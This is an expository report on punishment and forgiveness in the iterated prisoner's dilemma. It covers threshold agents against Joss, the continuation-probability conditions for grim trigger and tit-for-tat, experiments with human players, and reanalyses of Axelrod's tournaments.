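This happens regularly with Joss, another tournament entry. Joss plays tit-for-tat, except that it defects 10% of the time after its partner cooperates. Its rule in the reactive notation is (0.9, 0). The table shows three agents from the round in which a defection by Joss pushes them to their anger threshold, assuming Joss makes no further random defections. C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

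| Player | Round n | Round n + 1 | Round n + 2 | Round n + 3 | Round n + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | C |
| Joss, against tit-for-tat | D | C | D | C | D |
| Trustful agent | C | D | C | C | C |
| Joss, against the Trustful agent | D | C | D | C | C |
| Passive agent | C | D | D | D | D |
| Joss, against the Passive agent | D | C | D | D | D |

Against tit-for-tat, the alternation continues until Joss randomly defects in a round when it would otherwise have cooperated. Tit-for-tat also defects in that round. Each player then copies the other's defection, and neither cooperates again.

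With a 10% chance of a stray defection, the pair cooperates for about 9 rounds on average before the first one. The alternating phase then lasts about 19 rounds, because Joss can end it only in every other round. Both then defect for the remaining 172 rounds or so. Tit-for-tat gets about 244 points and Joss about 249, not far above the 200 each would get if both defected throughout.

Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues report that tit-for-tat averaged 228.4 points to Joss's 233.4, with tit-for-tat scoring between 213 and 255 in individual games. In the tournament, tit-for-tat scored 225 and Joss 230. These scores are a little below the estimate, but five games are a small sample when the result depends so much on when two chance events occur. Grim trigger scored 213 against Joss in the tournament, so forgiving gained tit-for-tat only 12 points.

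### How tolerance stops the echo

Both players do far better if the agent is tolerant and also quick to forgive.

| Agent | A, G | Agent's score | Joss's score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 228.4 | 233.4 | 461.8 |
| Accepting | 2, 1 | 417.2 | 478.2 | 895.4 |
| Trustful | 3, 1 | 449.4 | 523.4 | 972.8 |
| Passive | 3, 2 | 239.4 | 249.4 | 488.8 |

The Trustful agent does retaliate against Joss, in round n + 1 of the earlier table. Joss defects in response in round n + 2, as it would against tit-for-tat. But this defection only raises the Trustful agent's anger to 1 out of 3, so the agent keeps cooperating and Joss has no further defection to retaliate against.

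The Passive agent is just as tolerant of defection but needs two cooperative moves before it forgives. Joss cooperates once, sees the agent defect, and defects in return. The second cooperative move never comes, so the agent's tolerance only delays the point at which both players defect for the rest of the game. The Stubborn agent, which needs three cooperative moves, gets stuck in the same way and has the same score.

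Even the Trustful agent can get stuck in mutual defection. Each time it retaliates, there is a 10% chance that Joss randomly defects in the same round, and after that both keep defecting. This probably explains why joint scores in the thesis vary so much between games, with a standard deviation of 177 points.

Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues treat Joss as an exception to the rule that an agent loses points by being tolerant. Joss answers retaliation with more defection, so each time the agent holds back from punishing, it also prevents later defections by Joss. The random player and Tester do not react this way.

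The agent would do even better if it never punished Joss, because punishment does not change the 10% rate of Joss's random defections. An unconditional cooperator would average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points a round against Joss, or 540 in total, compared with 449.4 for the Trustful agent. Joss would get 640. One tournament entry, Downing, scored 540 to Joss's 634. Even RANDOM scored 416 against Joss, nearly twice as much as tit-for-tat, because its random cooperation kept interrupting the mutual defection.

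This does not make unconditional cooperation a good rule in general. Joss defects unprovoked at a fixed rate, but a partner that adapted to the agent might defect more and more often if the agent never retaliated.

Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues' main conclusion, that the Trustful agent is more successful than tit-for-tat, also depends heavily on the choice of opponents. They add up each agent's joint scores against all six opponents and get 5,895.6 for the Trustful agent and 5,230.8 for tit-for-tat. The games against Joss account for 511 of the roughly 665 points between them. The Trustful agent's own total is also higher than tit-for-tat's, at 2,662 compared with 2,609, but without Joss it would be 169 points lower than tit-for-tat's. The result is therefore useful to a designer who expects partners like Joss, but not to one who expects mostly random players.

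### Punishers with different thresholds

Two threshold agents often punish for different lengths of time. In an appendix to the thesis, Lloyd-Kelly works out what happens when an agent that cooperates in the first round meets each of the nine characters set to defect in the first round. No chance is involved, so each pair settles into a fixed pattern within a few rounds.

Tit-for-tat returns to mutual cooperation with only two of the nine opponents. It takes turns defecting with another tit-for-tat player and falls into permanent mutual defection with the other six. An Accepting agent reaches mutual cooperation with five, and a Trustful agent with eight.

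The ninth is the Distrustful agent, which retaliates after one defection but forgives only after three cooperative moves. The Trustful agent has exactly the opposite thresholds, and the two fit together badly:

- In rounds 1 to 3, the Distrustful agent defects while the Trustful agent cooperates and grows angry.
- In round 4, the Trustful agent finally defects, just as its partner has become grateful enough to cooperate.
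- The Trustful agent sees that cooperative move and forgives at once, while the Distrustful agent takes offence at once, and the cycle starts again.

The Trustful agent earns 5 points in every four rounds, an average of 1.25 per round, and the Distrustful agent earns 15, an average of 3.75. The Distrustful agent earns more than it could from mutual cooperation, although its rule contains no plan to exploit anyone.

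An opening defection can also ruin a game that would otherwise have gone well. When the Trustful agent opens by defecting against Tester, both players defect in round 1. Tester then switches to tit-for-tat, neither player ever cooperates, and the joint score falls from 1,111 to 400. All nine characters had lower total joint scores when they opened with defection.

In their follow-up paper, Lloyd-Kelly and colleagues placed 338 of these agents on a grid, with equal numbers of each character, and had them play their neighbours for 500 rounds. Every five rounds, the agents compared scores with nearby agents and could take on the character of the most successful one. The researchers ran 14 scenarios, each with 16 arrangements of neighbours. The scenarios varied in the share of agents that began by defecting and in how readily agents copied each other.

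In 12 of the 14 scenarios, the Trustful character was the most common in the arrangement with the highest joint score. The two exceptions were the scenarios in which 70% or 90% of the agents opened with cooperation. Less tolerant characters generally did better when fewer agents opened with defection. According to the paper, an agent surrounded by defectors needs patience to win them over, while one surrounded by cooperators gains more by not letting the occasional defector exploit it.

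That explanation fits the pairings above, but this population made tolerance more likely to succeed. Every agent followed some version of the anger-and-gratitude rule, so even the "defectors" would cooperate after at most three cooperative moves from a neighbour. The population included no unconditional defectors or random players, against whom the Trustful agent's patience would have earned it nothing.

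## When does the threat of punishment make cooperation pay?

Random players and unconditional defectors ignore punishment, but it can deter a partner who knows the punisher's rule and wants the highest possible score. That partner weighs the immediate gain from defecting against later losses, which count for more when the continuation probability δ is high.

### The condition for grim trigger

A partner who always cooperates with grim trigger expects 3/(1 − δ) points. A partner who defects gets 5 points in that round and at most 1 in each later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Until somebody defects, every round offers the same choice with the same expected future, so if defecting pays at all, it pays in round 1. Cooperating is at least as good when

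3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. For other payoffs, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At δ = 0.25, the partner expects 4 points from cooperating and about 5.3 from defecting. At δ = 0.9, it expects 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of experiments, describes grim trigger as the strongest possible punishment. A partner can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting, and once it has defected, grim trigger never lets it get more than that. If δ is below 1/2, no punishing strategy can make it worthwhile to cooperate in every round.

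### Why tit-for-tat needs a higher continuation probability

Tit-for-tat responds only to the partner's last move, so the partner has only three plans worth comparing: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. Alternating scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²).

| Partner's plan against tit-for-tat | Expected total | At δ = 0.6 | At δ = 0.9 |
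|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/(1 − δ) | 7.5 | 30 |
| Always defect | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 6.5 | 14 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 5/(1 − δ²) | 7.8 | 26.3 |

Against tit-for-tat, always defecting is no better than cooperating once δ reaches 1/2, just as with grim trigger. Alternating between defection and cooperation is harder to deter and requires δ to be at least 2/3. The partner gains 2 points when it defects and loses 3 in the next round, when it cooperates while tit-for-tat retaliates, so the loss offsets the gain only if 3δ is at least 2. In general, δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S) and must also meet the condition for grim trigger.

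When the continuation probability is between 1/2 and 2/3, grim trigger deters a partner who would exploit tit-for-tat. Rules that always leave a first defection unpunished, such as two-strikes grim and tit-for-two-tats, do not deter exploitation at any continuation probability.

### How long the punishment has to last

Now suppose a defection leads both players to defect for k rounds and then return to cooperation. The original defector gains 2 points at first and loses 2 in each of the k punishment rounds, so the threat works if

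δ + δ² + … + δ^k ≥ 1

With one round of punishment, δ would have to be 1, which is impossible in a game that might end after any round. With two rounds, δ + δ² must be at least 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62. Three rounds lower the requirement to about 0.54, and longer punishments bring it closer to grim trigger's 0.5.

Tit-for-tat can deter defection with one round of retaliation because the partner must cooperate during that round to end the punishment, and so scores 0. If the punishment instead lasted a fixed number of rounds, the partner could defect and score 1 in each.

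Win-stay, lose-shift has the same weakness as a one-round punishment. When one of two players using it defects, a single round of mutual defection follows, so the defector scores 5 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3. The undiscounted total is the same, but the larger payoff comes first, so defecting gives a higher discounted total at any δ below 1.

### Would the punisher carry out the threat?

A threat also has to be credible, meaning the punisher would still want to carry it out after a defection. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects once. In the next round, the offender will cooperate again, because it copies the wronged player's last move.

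If the wronged player retaliates, the two take turns defecting, and the wronged player expects 5/(1 − δ²) points from then on. If it forgives the defection, both go back to cooperating and it expects 3/(1 − δ). Forgiving is better for the wronged player whenever δ is above 2/3, and better for the offender at any δ. At δ = 0.9, forgiving gives each player 30 points, while retaliating gives the wronged player 26.3 and the offender 23.7.

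The figure of 2/3 appears again because the wronged player faces the same choice that the offender faced a round earlier, with a tit-for-tat partner who is about to cooperate. If δ is high enough to make the original defection a bad idea, retaliation is a bad idea too.

Two tit-for-tat players with δ above 2/3 are in Nash equilibrium, since neither would gain by adopting a different rule at the start. As long as both cooperate, neither has to carry out the threat to punish. Subgame perfection is stricter, because it requires that neither player can gain by departing from its rule while the other keeps to its own after every possible history, including those the two rules would never produce. Two tit-for-tat players fail this requirement because, after a lone defection, the wronged player would do better to forgive than to retaliate.

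At exactly 2/3 the wronged player is indifferent, but the pair is still not an equilibrium after a round of mutual defection. Tit-for-tat would then keep both players defecting, for an expected 3 points each. Either player could instead expect 6 points by cooperating once and then returning to tit-for-tat, since the two would then alternate between cooperating and defecting.

Grim trigger is subgame perfect when δ is at least 1/2, provided that a defection by either player starts the punishment. Under the usual definition, only the partner's defection starts it, so a player who defects by accident would try to cooperate in the next round, when its partner is certain to defect and it would do better to defect too. Under the amended rule, each player expects the other to defect forever after any defection, so cooperating would only lower its own score from 1 to 0 in that round. A two-round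 punishment triggered by either player's defection is also subgame perfect if δ is at least about 0.62.

The next table shows what happens at δ = 0.9 if one player defects in round 1 anyway and both then follow the same rule. Without the defection, each player would expect 30 points.

| Rule both players follow | Lowest δ that deters defection | Defector's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
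| Grim trigger, amended | 0.50 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| Three-round punishment | 0.54 | 27.1 | 22.1 |
| Two-round punishment | 0.62 | 28.6 | 23.6 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | 26.3 | 23.7 |
| One-round punishment | None | 30.2 | 25.2 |

Grim trigger deters defection at the lowest continuation probability (δ), but it does by far the most damage if deterrence fails. When δ is well above 0.62, a two-round punishment is enough to deter a well-informed, self-interested partner and does much less damage.

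Subgame perfection also requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two grim players stuck in mutual defection would both gain by agreeing to start cooperating again. If they could talk and expected to reach such an agreement, the threat of permanent punishment would deter defection much less.

### The folk theorem

The same kind of threat can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. According to the folk theorem for repeated games, if players are patient enough, almost any feasible pair of average payoffs can result from a subgame perfect equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In this game, a player can guarantee itself 1 point a round by always defecting.

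In the proof for the prisoner's dilemma, the players follow an agreed sequence of moves, and any departure from it triggers permanent mutual defection. The sequence can be very unfair. Suppose one player must cooperate in every round while the other defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even rounds. The exploited player averages 1.5 points a round and the exploiter averages 4.

At δ = 0.9, the exploited player expects 14.2 points from going along with this and only 10 from refusing at the start. If it refused in an even round, it would expect 14 points instead of 15.8. The threat of punishment therefore keeps it cooperating, which benefits the exploiter, who expects 40.5 points.

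Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. The theorem therefore shows only that punishment can sustain cooperation, not that players will cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches".

### When the players know the last round

All these conditions assume that another round may always follow. If both players know which round is the last, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so they will defect in the last round however they behaved earlier. This means neither can credibly threaten to punish a defection in the second-to-last round or promise to reward cooperation in it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

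The unravelling depends on both players reasoning this way. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, point out that against a partner known to play grim trigger for a fixed number of rounds, the best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. In a ten-round game, this earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting from the start.

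Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found significantly more cooperation in games that ended at random than in fixed-length games of the same expected length, according to Dal Bó and Fréchette. They also report that cooperation drops close to zero in the last round of fixed-length games, with no similar collapse in games that end at random.

One study in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey found no difference in average cooperation between the two kinds of game, but each subject played only one repeated game. They think this gave subjects too little chance to learn, which seems plausible because experience also makes people respond much more strongly to the continuation probability.

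### How much can a punisher forgive?

A punisher can forgive some defections at random and still deter a self-interested partner. In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin works out how many for memory-one strategies that always cooperate after mutual cooperation. His result uses long-run average payoffs, which amounts to treating the players as perfectly patient, and it allows the partner to use any strategy, however long its memory.

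Let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the punisher's probabilities of cooperating after CD, DC and DD, with its own move first. The partner can never average more than the mutual-cooperation payoff R if both of these conditions hold:

- p₃ × (T − R)/(R − S) ≤ 1 − p₂
- p₄ × (T − R)/(R − P) ≤ 1 − p₂

The conditions do not apply to a player that simply repeats its own last move forever, which Akin excludes.

The proof rests on counting how often the punisher switches between cooperating and defecting. It must stop cooperating as often as it starts again, give or take one switch. It stops only after the partner has exploited it, and it starts again only after a round in which it defected. Let v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the long-run shares of rounds with the same three results. Then

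(1 − p₂)v₂ = p₃v₃ + p₄v₄

The partner gets 2 points more than under mutual cooperation when it exploits the punisher, 3 fewer when the punisher exploits it, and 2 fewer when both defect. Its average score is therefore 3 + 2v₂ − 3v₃ − 2v₄. Substituting the value of v₂ from the equation above shows that this average can't exceed 3 if 2p₃ ≤ 3(1 − p₂) and p₄ ≤ 1 − p₂, which are Akin's two conditions with these payoffs.

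Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with probability g, so p₂ and p₄ are both g and p₃ is 1. The two conditions become g ≤ 1/3 and g ≤ 1/2. Both hold only if the punisher forgives at most one third of defections. Above that limit, a partner can profit by alternating between defection and cooperation. Above one half, the partner can also profit by always defecting.

At exactly 1/3, a partner who alternates still averages 3 points, the same as a partner who always cooperates, but the generous player's average falls to about 2.2. Akin calls a strategy "good" only if it satisfies both conditions by some margin. Against a good strategy, the partner can average 3 points only if the punisher does too. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both good with these payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift meets the second condition with no margin, so an unconditional defector averages 3 points against it, while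 win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.5.

The limit is lower if the game may end soon. A partner that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, unless the punisher forgives it. The expected loss is 3δ(1 − g), so the threat works if

g ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ)

The punisher can forgive about 26% of defections at δ = 0.9 but none at δ = 2/3, where generous tit-for-tat becomes ordinary tit-for-tat.

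### People facing a robot that never forgives

The derivations assume that the partner knows the punisher's rule and calculates correctly. Duffy and colleagues tested whether people calculate correctly when they know the rule. They had 100 students and 149 online workers play 24 repeated games each against a computer that played grim trigger. Subjects had to answer questions about the rule correctly before starting, and in every round the screen showed the computer's next move before they chose their own.

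Their payoffs were 120, 75, 30 and 15, which again give a critical continuation probability of 1/2. Each subject played four games at each of six values of δ, from 0.1 to 0.7. The best plan was to cooperate throughout the eight games in which δ was 0.67 or 0.7, and to defect throughout the other 16.

Only two students and one online worker made the best choice in all 48 rounds. Subjects responded to the threat gradually instead of switching from defection to cooperation at δ = 1/2. Students cooperated in about 10% of first rounds at δ = 0.1 and 76% at δ = 0.7, while online workers cooperated in 26% and 74%. At δ = 0.4, more than half of the first-round choices in both groups were cooperative, although defecting was better.

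Some of these mistakes cost little. At δ = 0.4, a subject who always cooperated could expect 125 points, compared with 140 for always defecting, and each point was worth one cent. But cost can't explain the whole pattern. Subjects defected at δ = 0.7 more often than they cooperated at δ = 0.1, even though defecting at δ = 0.7 was the more expensive mistake, lowering the expected total from 250 points to 190.

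Two other habits are harder to reconcile with the theory:

- 52% of students and 54% of online workers cooperated at least once after they had already defected in the same game. This could only lose them points, because the computer was certain to keep defecting.
- Many subjects cooperated at first and then defected, apparently trying to guess the last round. Only 22% of students and 31% of online workers never did this. Between the first and second halves of the experiment, it rose from 10% to 14% of the students' games.

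The first habit declined with practice and was less common among subjects who did better on a test of reflective thinking, which suggests confusion more than kindness towards a computer. The second habit is a mistake about chance, because the probability that the game would end after the current round never changed. If cooperating was right in round 1, it was still right in round 4.

Duffy and colleagues then ran a version with longer games for 101 new students, with δ as high as 0.85. Three of the students played perfectly. First-round cooperation was 70% at δ = 0.67 and 78% at δ = 0.85, so more than a fifth of opening moves were defections even at the higher δ, although punishment was certain and permanent.

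### People facing each other

People have to guess what rule their partner is using. Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices. They estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round at three continuation probabilities, using payoffs for which grim trigger can sustain cooperation with a δ of only 1/3.

| Game in the session | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
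|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners barely react to the continuation probability, while experienced players react strongly. This helps explain why experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, in which subjects played only one repeated game per treatment, found weak effects.

Across all the treatments, 14% of subjects cooperated at the start of their seventh game when the continuation probability was too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, and 49% did when it was high enough. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette likewise found that cooperation fell to low levels as subjects gained experience when no equilibrium could support it. A high enough continuation probability therefore seems close to necessary for lasting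 cooperation, but it is far from sufficient.

Cooperating is risky if the partner might always defect. Suppose a player thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect. With this report's payoffs, grim trigger is then the better choice only if δ is at least 0.6, compared with a minimum of 0.5 when the partner is certain to play grim trigger. At δ = 0.75, grim trigger is better if the chance of meeting another grim player is at least 20%, and at δ = 0.9 a chance of about 6% is enough. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates of cooperation only in games where this required chance is small. In practice, the threat of punishment therefore works best when δ is well above the minimum.

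They also report their own experiment, in which subjects specified complete strategies. In the treatments below, the temptation to defect was strong, and grim trigger needed a δ of about 0.72. The figures are percentages of subjects, and the rest chose other rules.

| δ | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat, but defects first | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
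| 0.75 | 47 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 17 | 39 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 22 | 6 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the probability of another round from 0.5 to 0.75 made little difference to cooperation, although it crossed the threshold for grim trigger. The large increase came between 0.75 and 0.9. This fits the argument about risk, because with these payoffs, a player who thinks a grim trigger partner and an unconditional defector are equally likely does better by cooperating once the probability exceeds about 0.82. The figures for 0.95 are less reliable because few subjects played that treatment.

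In 15 of 17 treatments from six studies, most strategies were always defecting, grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperation was rare in nearly all the treatments, so people who cooperate in these games are usually prepared to punish defection.

Players do not seem to care much whether their threats are credible in the game theorist's sense, since tit-for-tat was often more popular than grim trigger. This may do them little harm in games without errors, where two tit-for-tat players who both open with cooperation never have to carry out the threat.

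## How did punishing strategies do in Axelrod's tournaments and later ones?

Tit-for-tat became famous because it won both of the computer tournaments Axelrod held around 1980. Grim trigger finished seventh of 15 programs in the first and 52nd of 63 in the second. The results depended heavily on which other programs took part, so they are weaker evidence that a punisher should forgive than they seem.

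### The first tournament

Game theorists from five disciplines submitted the 14 entries (Axelrod 1984, *The Evolution of Cooperation*). The entrants knew that every game would last exactly 200 rounds and that only total points counted, so a program gained nothing by outscoring a particular opponent. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto (not the Rapoport of the 2015 re-analysis) submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest entry.

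The eight nice entries took the top eight places, with averages between 472 and 504 points a game. The best of the others, Graaskamp, averaged 401. Tit-for-tat came first with 504, and grim trigger, which James Friedman had entered, averaged 473. Both scored the same against each of the eight nice programs, so their 31-point gap comes entirely from the other seven opponents. Rapoport and colleagues reprint the table of scores.

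| Opponent | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Difference for grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight nice entries, total | 4,790 | 4,790 | 0 |
| Downing | 597 | 207 | −390 |
| Graaskamp | 597 | 307 | −290 |
| Feld | 280 | 235 | −45 |
| Tullock | 279 | 263 | −16 |
| Joss | 225 | 213 | −12 |
| Name withheld | 359 | 489 | +130 |
| RANDOM | 441 | 598 | +157 |
| All 15 games | 7,568 | 7,102 | −466 |

Grim trigger gained 287 points by never forgiving RANDOM and the anonymous entry, but lost 680 against Downing and Graaskamp.

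Grim trigger never cooperates again after its opponent defects. Its 207 to 202 result against Downing is possible only if the two never cooperated in the same round, so Downing must have defected in round 1. Tit-for-tat and Downing scored 597 each. They would get that score if Downing defected in rounds 1 and 2 and cooperated in round 3, while tit-for-tat was still retaliating, and both then cooperated for the remaining 197 rounds.

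The same arithmetic shows that Graaskamp and grim trigger cooperated for 50 rounds before Graaskamp defected. Grim trigger then defected for the rest of the game. Tit-for-tat returned to cooperation with Graaskamp, and each side lost only 3 points.

### The kingmakers

Axelrod called the programs Downing and Graaskamp "kingmakers" because they finished tenth and ninth but largely determined the order of the eight nice programs above them. Removing both from the score table shows how much they helped tit-for-tat.

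| Nice entry | Average over all 15 games | Average without Downing and Graaskamp |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 515 |
| Grofman | 482 | 504 |
| Shubik | 481 | 507 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 511 |
| Grim trigger (Friedman) | 473 | 507 |
| Davis | 472 | 506 |

Removing both kingmakers drops tit-for-tat from first to last among the nice entries, and grim trigger outscores it by about 16 points a game. Removing only one kingmaker puts tit-for-tat second.

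The first tournament is therefore good evidence that forgiving strategies score well when some partners defect early but can be brought back to cooperating. Two of the 14 entries were enough to decide the result, and the tournament doesn't show how common such partners are elsewhere.

### The second tournament

Axelrod then published an analysis of the results and invited new entries. He received 62 from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, and again added RANDOM. These entrants could draw lessons from the first tournament when they designed their programs (Axelrod 1980, *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*).

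This time the players did not know when a game would end. The announced rule gave each round a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes the median length 200 rounds. The continuation probability was therefore above 0.996, far more than the 2/3 that tit-for-tat needs to deter a well-informed partner. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. His account lists only four (63, 77, 151 and 308), but in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Vincent Knight and colleagues infer from the stated average that the fifth was 156.

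Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again. The biologist John Maynard Smith's tit-for-two-tats, a more lenient rule, came 24th. Friedman also entered again, and his program came 52nd. *Overview of past Tournaments*, part of the documentation for the open-source strategy library Axelrod-Python, identifies it as grim trigger, which is less forgiving than tit-for-tat.

Results again depended heavily on a few opponents. Axelrod found that a program's scores against five of the entries predicted about 98% of the variation in average scores.

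### Axelrod's explanation and the objections to it

Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Being nice kept it out of unnecessary conflict, and retaliating discouraged partners from continuing to defect. Forgiving helped restore cooperation. Because the rule was clear, a partner could work out how tit-for-tat would respond and see that cooperating was worthwhile.

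Rapoport and colleagues argue that tit-for-tat won only because of how Axelrod set up the competition. They re-ran the first tournament on paper in two stages, with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit-for-tat reached the final in 42% of tournaments, more often than any other program, but won only 11%. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and Stein and Rapoport's won 25%.

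Those two programs benefited from knowing when the game would end. Each beat tit-for-tat 600 to 595, the score that results when both players cooperate for 198 rounds and the program defects in the last two. Tit-for-tat still cooperates in round 199, so it can retaliate only in round 200. Axelrod counted both programs as nice despite the late defections.

Defecting at the end lowered tit-for-tat's score by 5 points without raising either program's score above the 600 it would have got by cooperating throughout. Most finalists were nice programs that scored about 600 against one another, so a few points could decide the final. The two-stage result is therefore better evidence about the effect of a known last round than about punishment, and Axelrod had already removed that problem in his second tournament.

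Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents they outscored. Tit-for-tat comes last by that measure, below even RANDOM, because it can never outscore an opponent. Feld, which came 11th on points, comes first.

This objection is weak. An unconditional defector never scores less than its partner, so counting wins rewards defection however few points the defector earns. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament of 176 strategies in which the unconditional defector outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents. None of the 15 strategies with the most wins was among the 15 with the most points.

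The objection about payoffs is harder to dismiss. Rapoport and colleagues suggest that tit-for-tat might not win if a lone defector gained 200 points and its partner lost 200, while each player gained 1 point from mutual cooperation and lost 1 from mutual defection. They did not run this tournament. But with those payoffs, even grim trigger deters defection only if the continuation probability is at least about 0.99, so punishment would have much less effect in games of ordinary length.

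Nice strategies as a group have succeeded more consistently than tit-for-tat. Together, the eight nice programs won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments. *Axelrod's Round-Robin Contest in a Classroom Setting* (Yamamoto, 2024) repeated the first tournament with strategies written by members of a university laboratory. Tit-for-tat did not win, but the nice strategies did as well as they had in Axelrod's tournament.

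### Running the second tournament again

No copy of the first tournament's code survives, but the Fortran code for the second tournament's entries does. Knight and colleagues got it working on modern computers and ran the tournament 25,000 times.

Tit-for-tat again had the highest average score, at 2.88 points a round, and the program that originally came last was last again. Of the 63 programs, 40 changed rank, most by only one to three places. The main exception near the top was Champion, which fell from second to 12th. Knight and colleagues found and corrected an error in its code, which did not reset its count of the partner's cooperative moves when a new game began. It is unclear whether the error affected the original result.

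Axelrod ran his tournament only once, and luck could have changed the winner. In 25,000 repetitions of the tournament, tit-for-tat won about 63% of the time, and Otto Borufsen's program, which originally came third, won 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can also break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks how often its partner has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the partner appears to play randomly or defects very often. This avoids tit-for-tat's poor result against a random player without switching to defection against every partner that defects once.

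The mix of programs also suited tit-for-tat. On average, the programs cooperated in 75% of rounds, and only those near the bottom of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants knew tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and designed programs to resemble it or to cooperate with programs like it.

They then tested how Axelrod's tournament would have turned out with up to four more entries, trying every combination from the 209 strategies they took from the Axelrod-Python library.

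| Extra entries | Combinations | Tit-for-tat wins | Borufsen's program wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% |

The 85% is not comparable with the original 63%, although Knight and colleagues describe it as an increase. The 63% is a share of single tournaments, in which luck matters, while the figures in the table come from games repeated 250 times, which removes most of the luck. With so many repetitions, tit-for-tat should beat the original field almost every time, because it has the highest average score. Adding one entry therefore probably lowers its chances, and in 32 of the 209 cases it changed the winner. There is no obvious reason why tit-for-tat does better with four extra entries than with three.

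Tit-for-tat is thus hard to beat as long as most of its opponents come from the original field. In a post introducing *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight thinks this suggests the field was unusually favourable to it, and calls it a mistake to generalise from that tournament.

### Noise and larger fields

The ranking changes much more when moves are sometimes reversed by mistake. Knight and colleagues repeated the second tournament with a 1% chance of reversing any move. A program by Mark Batell that had originally come 47th won. They also ran all the original entries together with the library's strategies, for a total of 272. The table gives the ranks of three punishing rules and RANDOM.

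| Rule | Original tournament (63) | Original field, 1% noise (63) | Large field (272) | Large field, 1% noise (272) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 28 | 57 | 70 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 24 | 38 | 132 | 104 |
| Grim trigger | 52 | 40 | 83 | 111 |
| RANDOM | 62 | 63 | 260 | 252 |

Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the noisy version is unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have allowed for errors if the rules had included them. Even so, an error rate of only 1% lowered tit-for-tat by 27 places.

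Grim trigger's position is less consistent. It finishes far behind tit-for-tat in the original field, but only 26 places behind in a field more than four times as large. In the large field without noise, it also finishes well ahead of tit-for-two-tats.

The most successful original entry in the large field was Borufsen's program, in 16th place. The top places went mostly to computer-trained strategies, but some rules written by people also did well. One was Gradual, a punishing strategy from 1997 whose original version came ninth. It answers the first defection with one defection, the second with two and so on, and follows each punishment with two cooperative moves. It can therefore become almost as severe as grim trigger towards a persistent defector, but it still gives other partners regular chances to return to cooperation.

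Forgiving punishers did best in a smaller tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012. The winner was a generous version of tit-for-tat that forgave one in eight defections when it had cooperated itself and one in four when both players had defected. Axelrod-Python lists 19 strategies, with generous tit-for-tat second on points, tit-for-two-tats third and grim trigger tenth. "Hard" tit-for-tat, which defects if the partner has defected in any of the last three rounds, came 12th.

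When Knight and colleagues added these strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, the same strategy won, with Borufsen's program second, generous tit-for-tat third and ordinary tit-for-tat fourth. This generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of defections, the most it can forgive without giving a patient partner a reason to exploit it.

Not every winner has relied on reciprocity. A 20th-anniversary tournament in 2004 attracted more than 200 programs, and a University of Southampton group won by submitting programs that worked as a team, three of which took top places, according to *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020). This result is little help in deciding how to treat an unknown partner, because the method depends on one entrant controlling several players.

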